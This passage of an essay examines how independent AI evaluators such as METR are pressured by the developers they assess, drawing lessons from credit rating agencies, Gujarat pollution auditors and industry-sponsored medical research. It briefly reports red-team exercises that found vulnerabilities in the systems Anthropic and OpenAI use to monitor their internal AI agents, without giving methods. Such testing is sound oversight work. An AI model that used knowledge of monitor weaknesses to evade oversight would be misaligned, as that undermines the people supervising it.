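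METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It disclosed both and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. A reader therefore knows roughly how much evidence is missing and what kind it was, but not whether another expert would have interpreted it the same way. Another expert might have disagreed, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

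METR disclosed two other facts that readers could not have learned from its results. Midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. During the same period, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, a kind of pressure evaluators seldom mention in print.

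Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from contradicting it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the risk report, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. METR had read a private version of the August risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested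 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a point no outsider could have made without access to the private report.

This is good evidence that METR was willing to publish something Anthropic might not like, though it is weaker than it first appears because Anthropic's interests were mixed. A finding that the company is accelerating may worry regulators but please investors, and Reuters described both Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. A finding that was bad for the company with every audience would be a better test.

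News coverage may omit the qualifications that METR was careful to include. AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and called METR an independent monitoring group. That summary leaves out the range and the redactions, and many legislators will probably hear the finding in roughly that form.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

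An evaluator working inside a developer's company learns a lot from the staff, who know which records exist and which official descriptions are out of date. The developer has power over its staff even if it has none over the evaluator.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. He said talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

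The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee can break a sensible confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator, and a company can use such a rule to punish someone for being too frank. The effect on other employees may be similar in both cases. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If colleagues now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, a later report might give the number of interviews without showing how guarded the answers were.

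OpenAI did not prevent METR from publishing criticism after the firings. About two weeks later, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. But they tested the system as it stood on or before July 21, so their results can't show how freely OpenAI's staff spoke to evaluators after the firings.

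### The case for working inside a developer

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who try to avoid these pressures by staying outside a company and testing only what it sells would miss some of the most important risks. Developers now use their best models in their own research and operations, and the danger depends partly on what those models have permission to do, whether anyone is monitoring them, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. An outsider who can only prompt a model and read its replies can't examine any of this.

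The first pilot supports the argument for placing evaluators onsite. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Working onsite can also be more secure than sending sensitive material elsewhere. Onsite evaluators can ask nearby staff about unexpected findings, and if they already know the systems, they can respond faster when something goes wrong. Inspectors already work onsite in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but they often have legal powers of entry, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

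Evaluators who spend months working in a developer's office face a greater risk that familiarity will compromise their independence. They also become attractive recruits, as the job offer to METR's team member showed.

Other risks come from measures meant to protect trade secrets. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having developers' employees observe embedded teams as they work. Charnock and colleagues also list supervision as a possible safeguard, along with vetting, limits on what evaluators can take offsite, and cooling-off periods. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a training method, but would also hear which questions the evaluator asks and which employees answer them frankly. A supervisor who watched only the movement of files would interfere less with candid interviews, but would also do less to stop evaluators from leaving with secrets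 they had memorized.

The negotiators also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A large evaluator could comply with a rule on individuals by assigning separate teams, but under a rule on whole organizations, METR might have had to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, when it did embedded work at both. An evaluator restricted to one developer can't compare it directly with a rival, and has fewer alternatives if the relationship deteriorates. Few organizations can do this work, so a broad ban might leave some developers without a qualified evaluator.

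Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on terms in advance to reduce developers' discretion. Evaluators should see what employees doing similar work can see, and a developer that refuses a request should explain why. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter and say whether any redactions matter to the conclusions. Developers should have only a narrow right to redact, and should never remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. METR's November terms met the condition on disclosing redactions. But a right to remove any non-public information is much broader than Charnock and colleagues propose, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

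They also want assessments to be continuous. This would weaken the threat of not being invited back, because the developer would no longer decide each time whether to invite the evaluator. But it would also keep the same people working together for longer, which would worsen the problem of familiarity. Rotating staff could help, but it would sacrifice some of the knowledge that makes embedded work useful.

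### Who controls the infrastructure?

Many evaluators can't run the tests they design, which is a more basic problem than redaction. Adan and colleagues developed a framework for studying this problem, called PAAI after its four parts. *Power* is who decides what to test and who controls the resources. *Access* covers the terms on which others provide those resources, including time limits and publication rules. *Adequacy* is whether the arrangement allows tests that are rigorous enough and suited to where people will use the system. *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish freely and keep working without someone else's approval.

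The framework divides power in two. Design authority is control over the tasks, the definitions of harm and the scoring. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. An evaluator can have one without the other, which gives four possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
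| Extractive collaboration | Others, mostly or entirely | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in joint testing |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody provides it | AfroBench, a set of tests in African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly, but with too few resources to expand or continue | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
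| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | The EU AI Office in joint testing |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects carried out between 2022 and 2025. African participants often supplied data, knowledge of languages and ideas for tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and the overall method. Control over design alone did not produce more than partial independence in any project. Researchers at Kenya's institute contributed to a 2025 international test of AI agents but did not control it. They built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any of the models.

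The researchers asked whether this division of labor reflected a shortage of resources in Africa or the way institutions organize shared testing. They examined the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, most of whose members are from high-income countries. They found a similar division, in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. A shortage of resources in Africa is therefore a less complete explanation, although three exercises are too few to establish a general rule.

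The African evidence is also limited. The researchers began with more than 200 candidate sources and kept only projects with enough documentation to classify. Two of the twelve projects reviewed other people's tests or evidence and never needed to run a model. Because the researchers worked from documents, they may have missed informal control or undocumented work. They acknowledge that the record doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the 2025 test alone.

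The framework also helps explain METR's position at Anthropic, although Adan and colleagues didn't apply it there. METR chose its methods and wrote its conclusions, so it had much of the design authority. Anthropic controlled the internal data, the offices and the unreleased models, and could cancel part of the planned work. METR's position most closely resembles dependent innovation, the same arrangement as AfroBench, despite METR's far larger budget. More donations would let METR hire more people but wouldn't give it a right to continued access.

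## What do credit rating agencies show about judges paid by those they judge?

Bond investors have used credit rating agencies for more than a century, and for about fifty years the borrowers being rated have chosen and paid most of those agencies. That is much longer than AI evaluators have worked for those they judge, and economists have had time to measure how the arrangement affects ratings.

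### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an opinion, given as a letter grade, about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower, usually a company or government that sells bonds, is called the issuer. On the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA or "triple-A" is the best grade, BBB and above count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Most grades contain smaller steps called notches.

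From 1909 until around 1970, credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the issuers of the bonds instead. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* explains why. Once an agency had sold a rating to a few subscribers, others could photocopy it or infer it from the bond's price, so too few people paid. Issuers were willing to pay because a bond sells for more when buyers trust its rating. Issuers could also supply confidential figures. Before 1970, agencies had worked from the same public information as everyone else, and their ratings predicted no better than other measures. By 2011, issuers were paying for 99% of outstanding ratings from agencies registered in the United States.

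Both reasons apply to AI evaluation. Anyone can read a published evaluation for free, so few readers will pay for it, and the developer has the information that the evaluator needs.

The law gave issuers another reason to buy ratings. Around 1930 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises US national banks, began to treat bonds rated BBB or higher more favorably. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, created a category of recognized agencies, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and used their ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Many pension and money market funds could buy only highly rated debt. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this a "regulatory license", and Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, uses the idea to explain why the agencies prospered. An issuer that needs a good rating to reach these buyers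 will pay for one even if it thinks the agency predicts defaults badly.

### Triple-A mortgages

In the 2000s, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. Holders of the senior tranches were repaid first, so losses had to wipe out the junior tranches before reaching them. Most of a pool could therefore earn a triple-A rating even if many of the homeowners were poor risks. Banks then pooled junior tranches from many deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced those up too, and the agencies rated most of the new slices triple-A. The method was sound only if the loans didn't all default at the same time.

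The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used Moody's as its case study. It counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's rated triple-A from 2000 to 2007, while only six private-sector American companies had that grade in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave the grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it eventually downgraded 83% of those it rated triple-A that year. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the commission's staff, put the total value of the mortgage securities Moody's rated over the whole period at $4.7 trillion, with another $736 billion in collateralized debt obligations.

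Investment banks openly pressured the agencies. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the inquiry that banks routinely threatened to take their next deal to Fitch and S&P. One banker, angry about a possible change to S&P's ratings, emailed an S&P analyst to warn that the change would kill the agency's residential mortgage business. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. According to Insurance Journal (2011), documents released by the subcommittee showed that Moody's and S&P had ignored internal warnings about the mortgage market.

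Besides fees, the Commission blamed the failure on faulty computer models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff despite record profits, and a lack of meaningful public oversight. An agency with no conflict of interest might have made the same modeling mistake, since house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country for decades. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reported that the Commission's six Democrats endorsed the report and its four Republicans dissented. But three of the Republicans wrote a joint dissent that also listed failures in credit ratings among the causes of the crisis, so members of both parties agreed on that point despite the split vote.

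Downgrades also overstate how much money investors lost. Triple-A tranches of privately issued mortgage securities had lost less than 6% on average by 2013, though even that is a poor result for debt that should survive another Great Depression. CDOs did much worse. By the end of 2009, more than half of the triple-A CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007, by value, had fallen to junk or lost some principal.

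### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's estimate is right on average but has a random error with standard deviation *s*, a measure of how widely the estimates scatter. An issuer asks two agencies for a preliminary opinion and pays only the agency with the higher one to publish its rating. The average of the two opinions is unbiased, but the higher one exceeds that average by half the gap between them. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 1.13*s*, so the published rating is too high by about 0.56*s* on average. This bias rises to about 0.85*s* with three agencies and 1.54*s* with ten.

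If *s* is one notch, an issuer who shops among three honest agencies gains nearly a notch. The gain is smaller if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if they always agree. With two agencies, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the gain from 0.56*s* to 0.40*s*.

An investor who knew how many opinions the issuer had sought could subtract the expected bias, but usually the investor sees only the published rating. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) linked the problem to the complexity of the product being rated. Agencies disagree more about complicated bonds than simple ones, so issuers gain more from shopping for the best rating when the product is complex. This would help explain why ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better than ratings of CDOs.

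More competition can therefore make ratings worse, although regulators had long complained that too few agencies controlled the market. Each new agency gives the issuer another opinion to choose from. Agencies that know this also have a reason to be lenient, because a strict agency loses the fee.

### When reputation is worth less than the fee

The agencies' main defense was that nobody would buy ratings from a firm known for inflating them. This is true, but it restrains an agency only when it has enough to lose. In a simple model, a lenient rating earns the agency a fee *F*, investors find out with probability *p*, and the agency then loses future income with a present value of *V*. Inflating the rating is profitable whenever *F* is greater than *p* × *V*.

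Suppose the fee is $500,000 and exposure would cost the agency $8 million. In a boom, when few loans default, the chance of exposure might be 5%, for an expected cost of $400,000, less than the fee. In a recession, the chance might be 25% and the expected cost $2 million. An agency that cared only about money would inflate ratings in the boom and become strict in the recession, after investors had bought the bonds.

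*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) analyzes a fuller version of this problem. In its model, agencies compete for issuers, who can choose to buy only the most favorable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are more of these trusting investors and when the agencies risk less damage to their reputation. Both conditions are typical of booms. Competition can make the market less efficient than it would be with a single agency, because issuers can shop around for a better rating.

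*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a model in which reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates every time. An agency that investors already trust gains little more from another honest rating and can earn the most from a dishonest one. So a good track record may be less reassuring when an agency depends heavily on one kind of client.

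These models assume that agencies respond to money in a fairly calculating way. In practice, an analyst might take too much pride in their work to inflate a rating, or might inflate one without realizing it.

### Measuring the bias

When ratings are high, it's hard to tell whether the agency was lenient or the borrowers were sound. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) addresses this problem by comparing ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, from the two largest agencies, Moody's and S&P. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

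Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the change. The increase was concentrated in bonds that would bring S&P larger fees or that had lower credit quality, which suggests that S&P raised its ratings because of who was paying, rather than because issuers had started to show it reassuring private information. This is probably the best evidence that who pays affects the judgment, although it comes from one change at one agency fifty years ago.

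The evidence on competition is weaker. Becker and Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare the two older agencies' ratings at different levels of Fitch's market share. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at predicting defaults and less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

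Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined this result and found no sign that competition inflated ratings once they controlled for hidden differences between industries. Fitch may have gained market share in industries where ratings were already high for other reasons. Its growth therefore does not establish that competition makes agencies more lenient, though the theory is plausible.

Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of a leading agency's main model and found that the agency often made the triple-A portion larger than the model implied. The likely legitimate reasons did not explain these adjustments well. Deals that did worse in the model received larger adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the triple-A CDOs met only the agency's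 own standard for AA. After allowing for both the adjustments and the looser standard, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average triple-A tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating.

An analyst's judgment can improve on a model, so an adjustment alone is not proof of bias. But the deals that received the most generous adjustments did worse afterward, which should not have happened if the adjustments reflected real insight.

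It is harder to separate the damage done by shopping from the damage done by agencies lowering their standards to compete. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which fits shopping, because an issuer who gets one good rating and one bad one will publish only the good one. Among single-rated tranches, those rated by S&P did worst. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found the opposite pattern for triple-A CDO tranches, which defaulted more often if both Moody's and S&P had rated them than if only one had. They also found that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which makes a second rating much less useful.

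### The defense of issuer-pays

In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive defended the company's mortgage ratings before the Senate. He said that the loans had at first performed as expected, and that the 2006 triple-A securities would have survived if the economy had not deteriorated in an unprecedented and unanticipated way. This was the company's account of its own conduct, given by an executive it paid. The account is partly right, since few forecasters predicted how far house prices would fall, but it doesn't explain why a CDO rating would depart from an agency's own model.

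*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the agencies more broadly. The institute's web page for the paper names no funder. Mandel acknowledges the conflict of interest but argues that investors can correct for it. Most buyers want bonds with ratings from several agencies, and those who see only one rating trust it less and demand a higher return. In the data Mandel compiled, mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings in 2006 had lower default rates ten years later, so the ratings contained useful information even in the worst-hit markets.

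Independent research supports the point about investors. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that during the boom, buyers demanded higher returns on mortgage tranches from large issuers than on similarly rated tranches from small ones, and that the large issuers' tranches later fell further in price. Investors apparently guessed that the biggest clients were getting the most generous ratings.

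Discounting inflated ratings protects only the people who know to do it. A fund whose rules allow it to buy triple-A debt can also buy bonds whose triple-A rating is inflated. Because such rules depend on the grade itself, ratings can mislead even when they rank bonds correctly. If an agency raised every grade by two notches, safer bonds would still default less often than riskier ones, but investors who relied on the grades to limit their losses would be misled.

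Mandel also argues that an agency should be judged on whether it follows its published methods, because nobody can predict a crisis. Griffin and Tang's results are damaging by that test. Mandel notes that the government's lawsuits against S&P and Moody's were settled, in 2015 and 2017, without a finding of fraud. But S&P paid about $1.4 billion and Moody's about $864 million, and both cases included complaints that the agencies had not followed their own procedures.

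The better argument for issuer-pays is that it gives agencies access to private information. Bush, whose article the University of Surrey's law school funded and who declares no conflict of interest, credits it with this benefit while calling it the root cause of inflated ratings. Until 2010, American disclosure rules expressly exempted rating agencies from limits on what a company could tell selected outsiders. Bonsall (2014), an academic accounting study of the agencies' original switch to issuer-pays, found that ratings became better predictors once issuers paid. This is compatible with Jiang, Stanford and Xie's result, because an agency can learn more about every borrower, rank them more accurately, and still rate all of them slightly too high.

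In product safety, Mandel points to UL, an American testing organization founded in 1894 that manufacturers pay to certify their electrical goods. The system seems to work well, although people regularly question UL's objectivity. Dangerous defects, such as a toaster catching fire, show up soon and in customers' homes, many manufacturers need certificates, and UL tests against detailed written standards. These conditions seem to matter at least as much as who pays.

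### What the reforms changed

According to Bush, the SEC concluded in 2003, before the crisis, that issuers' influence had not led to significant conflicts of interest, because the agencies had policies to protect their analysts' objectivity. In 2008, after examining the agencies' practices, SEC staff found that some let key people in the ratings process take part in discussions about fees, contrary to those policies.

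After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year, and tried to make the agencies easier to sue. Bradshaw, writing as a law student, argues that much of the legal reliance on ratings survived and that courts and regulators quickly weakened the new liability. When the Act exposed the agencies to liability for ratings quoted in bond documents, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Because SEC rules required some of those documents to include ratings, sales of asset-backed bonds stalled until the SEC agreed not to enforce the requirement. The agencies could resist being held responsible because regulators had made them so hard to do without.

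HousingWire's *Nation's credit rating agencies are put under the SEC's microscope* reported that SEC staff found 487 violations in their annual examinations of the agencies from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 11.5%, or about 56, concerned conflicts of interest, and 30.6% involved agencies not following their own policies, procedures or rating methods.

Rules that the SEC (2014) adopted to carry out Dodd-Frank also make it harder to hide unfavorable opinions. Companies selling asset-backed securities must publish the findings of every third-party due diligence report (an outside check of the underlying loans) they obtain, so they can't commission three reports and publish only the best one.

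Congress did not ban the issuer-pays model. Senator Al Franken proposed having a board assign an agency to each new structured product, so that the issuer would still pay but could no longer choose the agency. The final Act told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting report, from December 2012, but the SEC never adopted the system, nor did it follow the Senate subcommittee's suggestion to rank agencies by accuracy. The European Union also kept the issuer-pays model, but it requires two ratings for structured products and makes issuers change agencies periodically for some of them.

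The market has changed little. The three largest agencies still account for about 93% of outstanding ratings from registered agencies in the United States. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* puts the same three agencies' share at about 92%. All three charge issuers. The largest agency that charges investors, the Economist Intelligence Unit, has 1.9%.

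Ratings shopping may also have moved to private ratings, which are shared only among the parties to a deal. Insurers now hold many private loans rated this way. The association of American insurance regulators found in a study that private ratings from smaller agencies were notably higher on average than its own assessments. Kroll, which competes with the big three agencies, called the research statistically unsound. European regulators are also looking at private ratings, and Fitch and several smaller agencies have responded to ESMA's *Call for Evidence on the restricted subscription and private credit ratings*.

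Independence from issuers doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Egan-Jones became known as an agency paid by investors, but in 2013 the SEC barred it from rating asset-backed and government securities for at least 18 months because it had exaggerated its experience when it applied to register. In August 2026 the SEC again declined to register it for those two classes. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected it could address any concerns.

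### How far does the comparison with AI evaluation go?

In some ways AI evaluators are more exposed to pressure than rating agencies. Moody's could lose an investment bank and still have thousands of companies and governments to rate, but an evaluator that specializes in frontier models has only a handful of possible clients. Most of its future income, which should keep it honest according to the reputation models, comes from the same companies that might prefer leniency.

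Like issuers, developers choose their evaluators. The science of evaluation is unsettled, so competent testers may disagree widely about the same model, which means *s* is large in the shopping arithmetic. Hiring more evaluators makes an assessment more reliable if the developer publishes every report, but otherwise it gives the developer more reports to choose from. A developer can also shop with a single evaluator by commissioning several tests and citing only the reassuring ones. An inexpensive remedy, based on the SEC's due diligence rule, is to require developers to disclose every outside evaluation they commission, even if some details have to stay secret.

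The law does not yet rely on AI evaluations as heavily as it relied on credit ratings. This could change if governments require audits or license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. If a developer needs an IVO's approval to sell a model or limit its liability, the approval is worth buying even if it is inaccurate. Developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient IVO, and governments that depend on a few IVOs might find it hard to discipline them.

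Bonds either default or don't, so with enough bonds and enough time, anyone can check whether an agency's triple-A debt defaulted as rarely as it should have. AI evaluators seldom get such feedback. Suppose an evaluator says that each model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but the true figure is 3%. If ten models operate for two years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 82% at a 1% risk and 54% at a 3% risk, so two years without one would hardly help to show which figure is right. With a thousand independent bonds, the same difference in risk would mean about thirty defaults a year instead of ten, which is easy to notice.

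Narrower predictions are easier to score. If an evaluator reports that a safeguard is hard to break and hobbyists break it within a week of release, readers have evidence about the evaluator's reliability. Later testers can also find abilities in a released model that the first evaluator missed. But developers replace models quickly, and outsiders may never get to test claims about an unreleased internal model. Concern for reputation will therefore probably restrain AI evaluators less than it restrained rating agencies, whose record was much easier to check.

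AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the bond price. Investors who distrusted a large issuer's ratings could demand a higher return, and they risked their own money if they guessed wrong. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made possible may never have used the model or read its evaluation.

A bank could hardly sell a mortgage security without a rating, but AI developers can still release many models without an outside evaluation. This reduces the demand for flattering reports. It also gives evaluators less bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes their terms can often skip the evaluation.

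The bond market never had a rater funded by donations, as METR is. Rating agencies began charging issuers because it was hard to get investors to pay for ratings that others could read free. Donations solve this problem because donors will pay for a report that everyone can read. But donors who fear AI may prefer alarming results, the opposite of what bond issuers want.

A judge who takes no money from issuers may also improve the work of those who do. Xia, in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014), compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, then paid by investors, began to cover them. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, apparently because a rival with different incentives made its mistakes easier to notice. Becker and Milbourn found the reverse when the new competitor also charged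 issuers. Xia's result suggests that a donation-funded evaluator could make developer-paid ones more careful, provided that both examine the same models. However, METR needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, whereas Egan-Jones could rate a company from public information.

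## Would it help if someone else chose and paid the auditor?

Congress never tried Senator Franken's idea of a board that would assign rating agencies to bonds, so we don't know whether it would have worked. The best direct evidence comes from a two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

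### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom the plant hires and pays. Private auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would usually have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

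The researchers left about half of 473 plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, which the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

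Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a check. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had also placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

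Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The same firm was more truthful because the terms were different, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. If AI evaluators are similar, an organization's good record on donor-funded work is weaker evidence than one might hope of how it will behave when a developer chooses and pays it.

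Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but usually responded that way to readings more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behavior when the plants expected someone to act on the results. A developer that expects no reaction from regulators or customers would likewise have little reason to fix what an honest evaluator finds.

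The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so they introduced the changes as a package, and the experiment can't show whether random assignment or central payment would work alone. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can simply keep the extra money. If someone checks them but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And if the fee is too low, even an auditor with no reason to please the plant can't afford to take the samples. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, since reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. But accuracy pay began for the whole treatment group at once, so something else could have caused the rise.

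Two differences matter when applying the result to AI. The researchers raised the money for the pool and assigned the auditors themselves, so they did not test a fund that polluters pay for or an administrator that must withstand years of lobbying. Smoke is also easier to check than an AI model, because a second engineer can sample the same chimney and compare the readings. Two competent AI evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is.

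### How honest people come to favor the payer

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their figures were false, but research on medicine suggests that the payer's interests can affect results even when nobody invents anything. For Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*). The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturer-sponsored studies would. For side effects the ratio was 1.37, but the interval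 (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

Some of this gap may be innocent, because a company would rather pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work. But a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poorly chosen dose, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). A careful reader of the methods might therefore find nothing wrong.

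An AI evaluation can be slanted in the same way. If a developer chooses which dangers an evaluator examines and how long the work may take, the evaluator can do everything correctly and still produce a reassuring report. Having someone else choose the evaluator would not fix this unless someone other than the developer also approved the test plan.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the process by which honest accountants come to favor their clients. An auditor makes many small judgments on questions with no clear answer, and people find arguments more convincing when they like the conclusion. An auditor who accepts a slightly generous estimate one year starts from that estimate the next, and rejecting a similar one would mean admitting the earlier mistake. After several years the accounts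 may be badly wrong, although the auditor never decided to mislead anyone. Penalties for fraud do little to prevent this because they deter only people who know they are cheating.

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported an experiment in which they gave 139 professional auditors ambiguous accounting cases. They asked some to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. The auditors had no real client to lose, so the effect might well be larger with a real one.

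The Gujarat results are better evidence about deliberate false reporting than about this kind of gradual bias, which is probably the greater danger for AI evaluators. Having an outsider assign the evaluator should still help, because an evaluator the developer can't rehire or drop has less reason to want a particular answer. But it wouldn't reduce bias that comes from liking the developer's staff or sharing their opinions.

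### How a pooled fund for AI would work

The most detailed plan for AI is *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026). It proposes that companies pay into a compulsory fund and have no say in who evaluates them.

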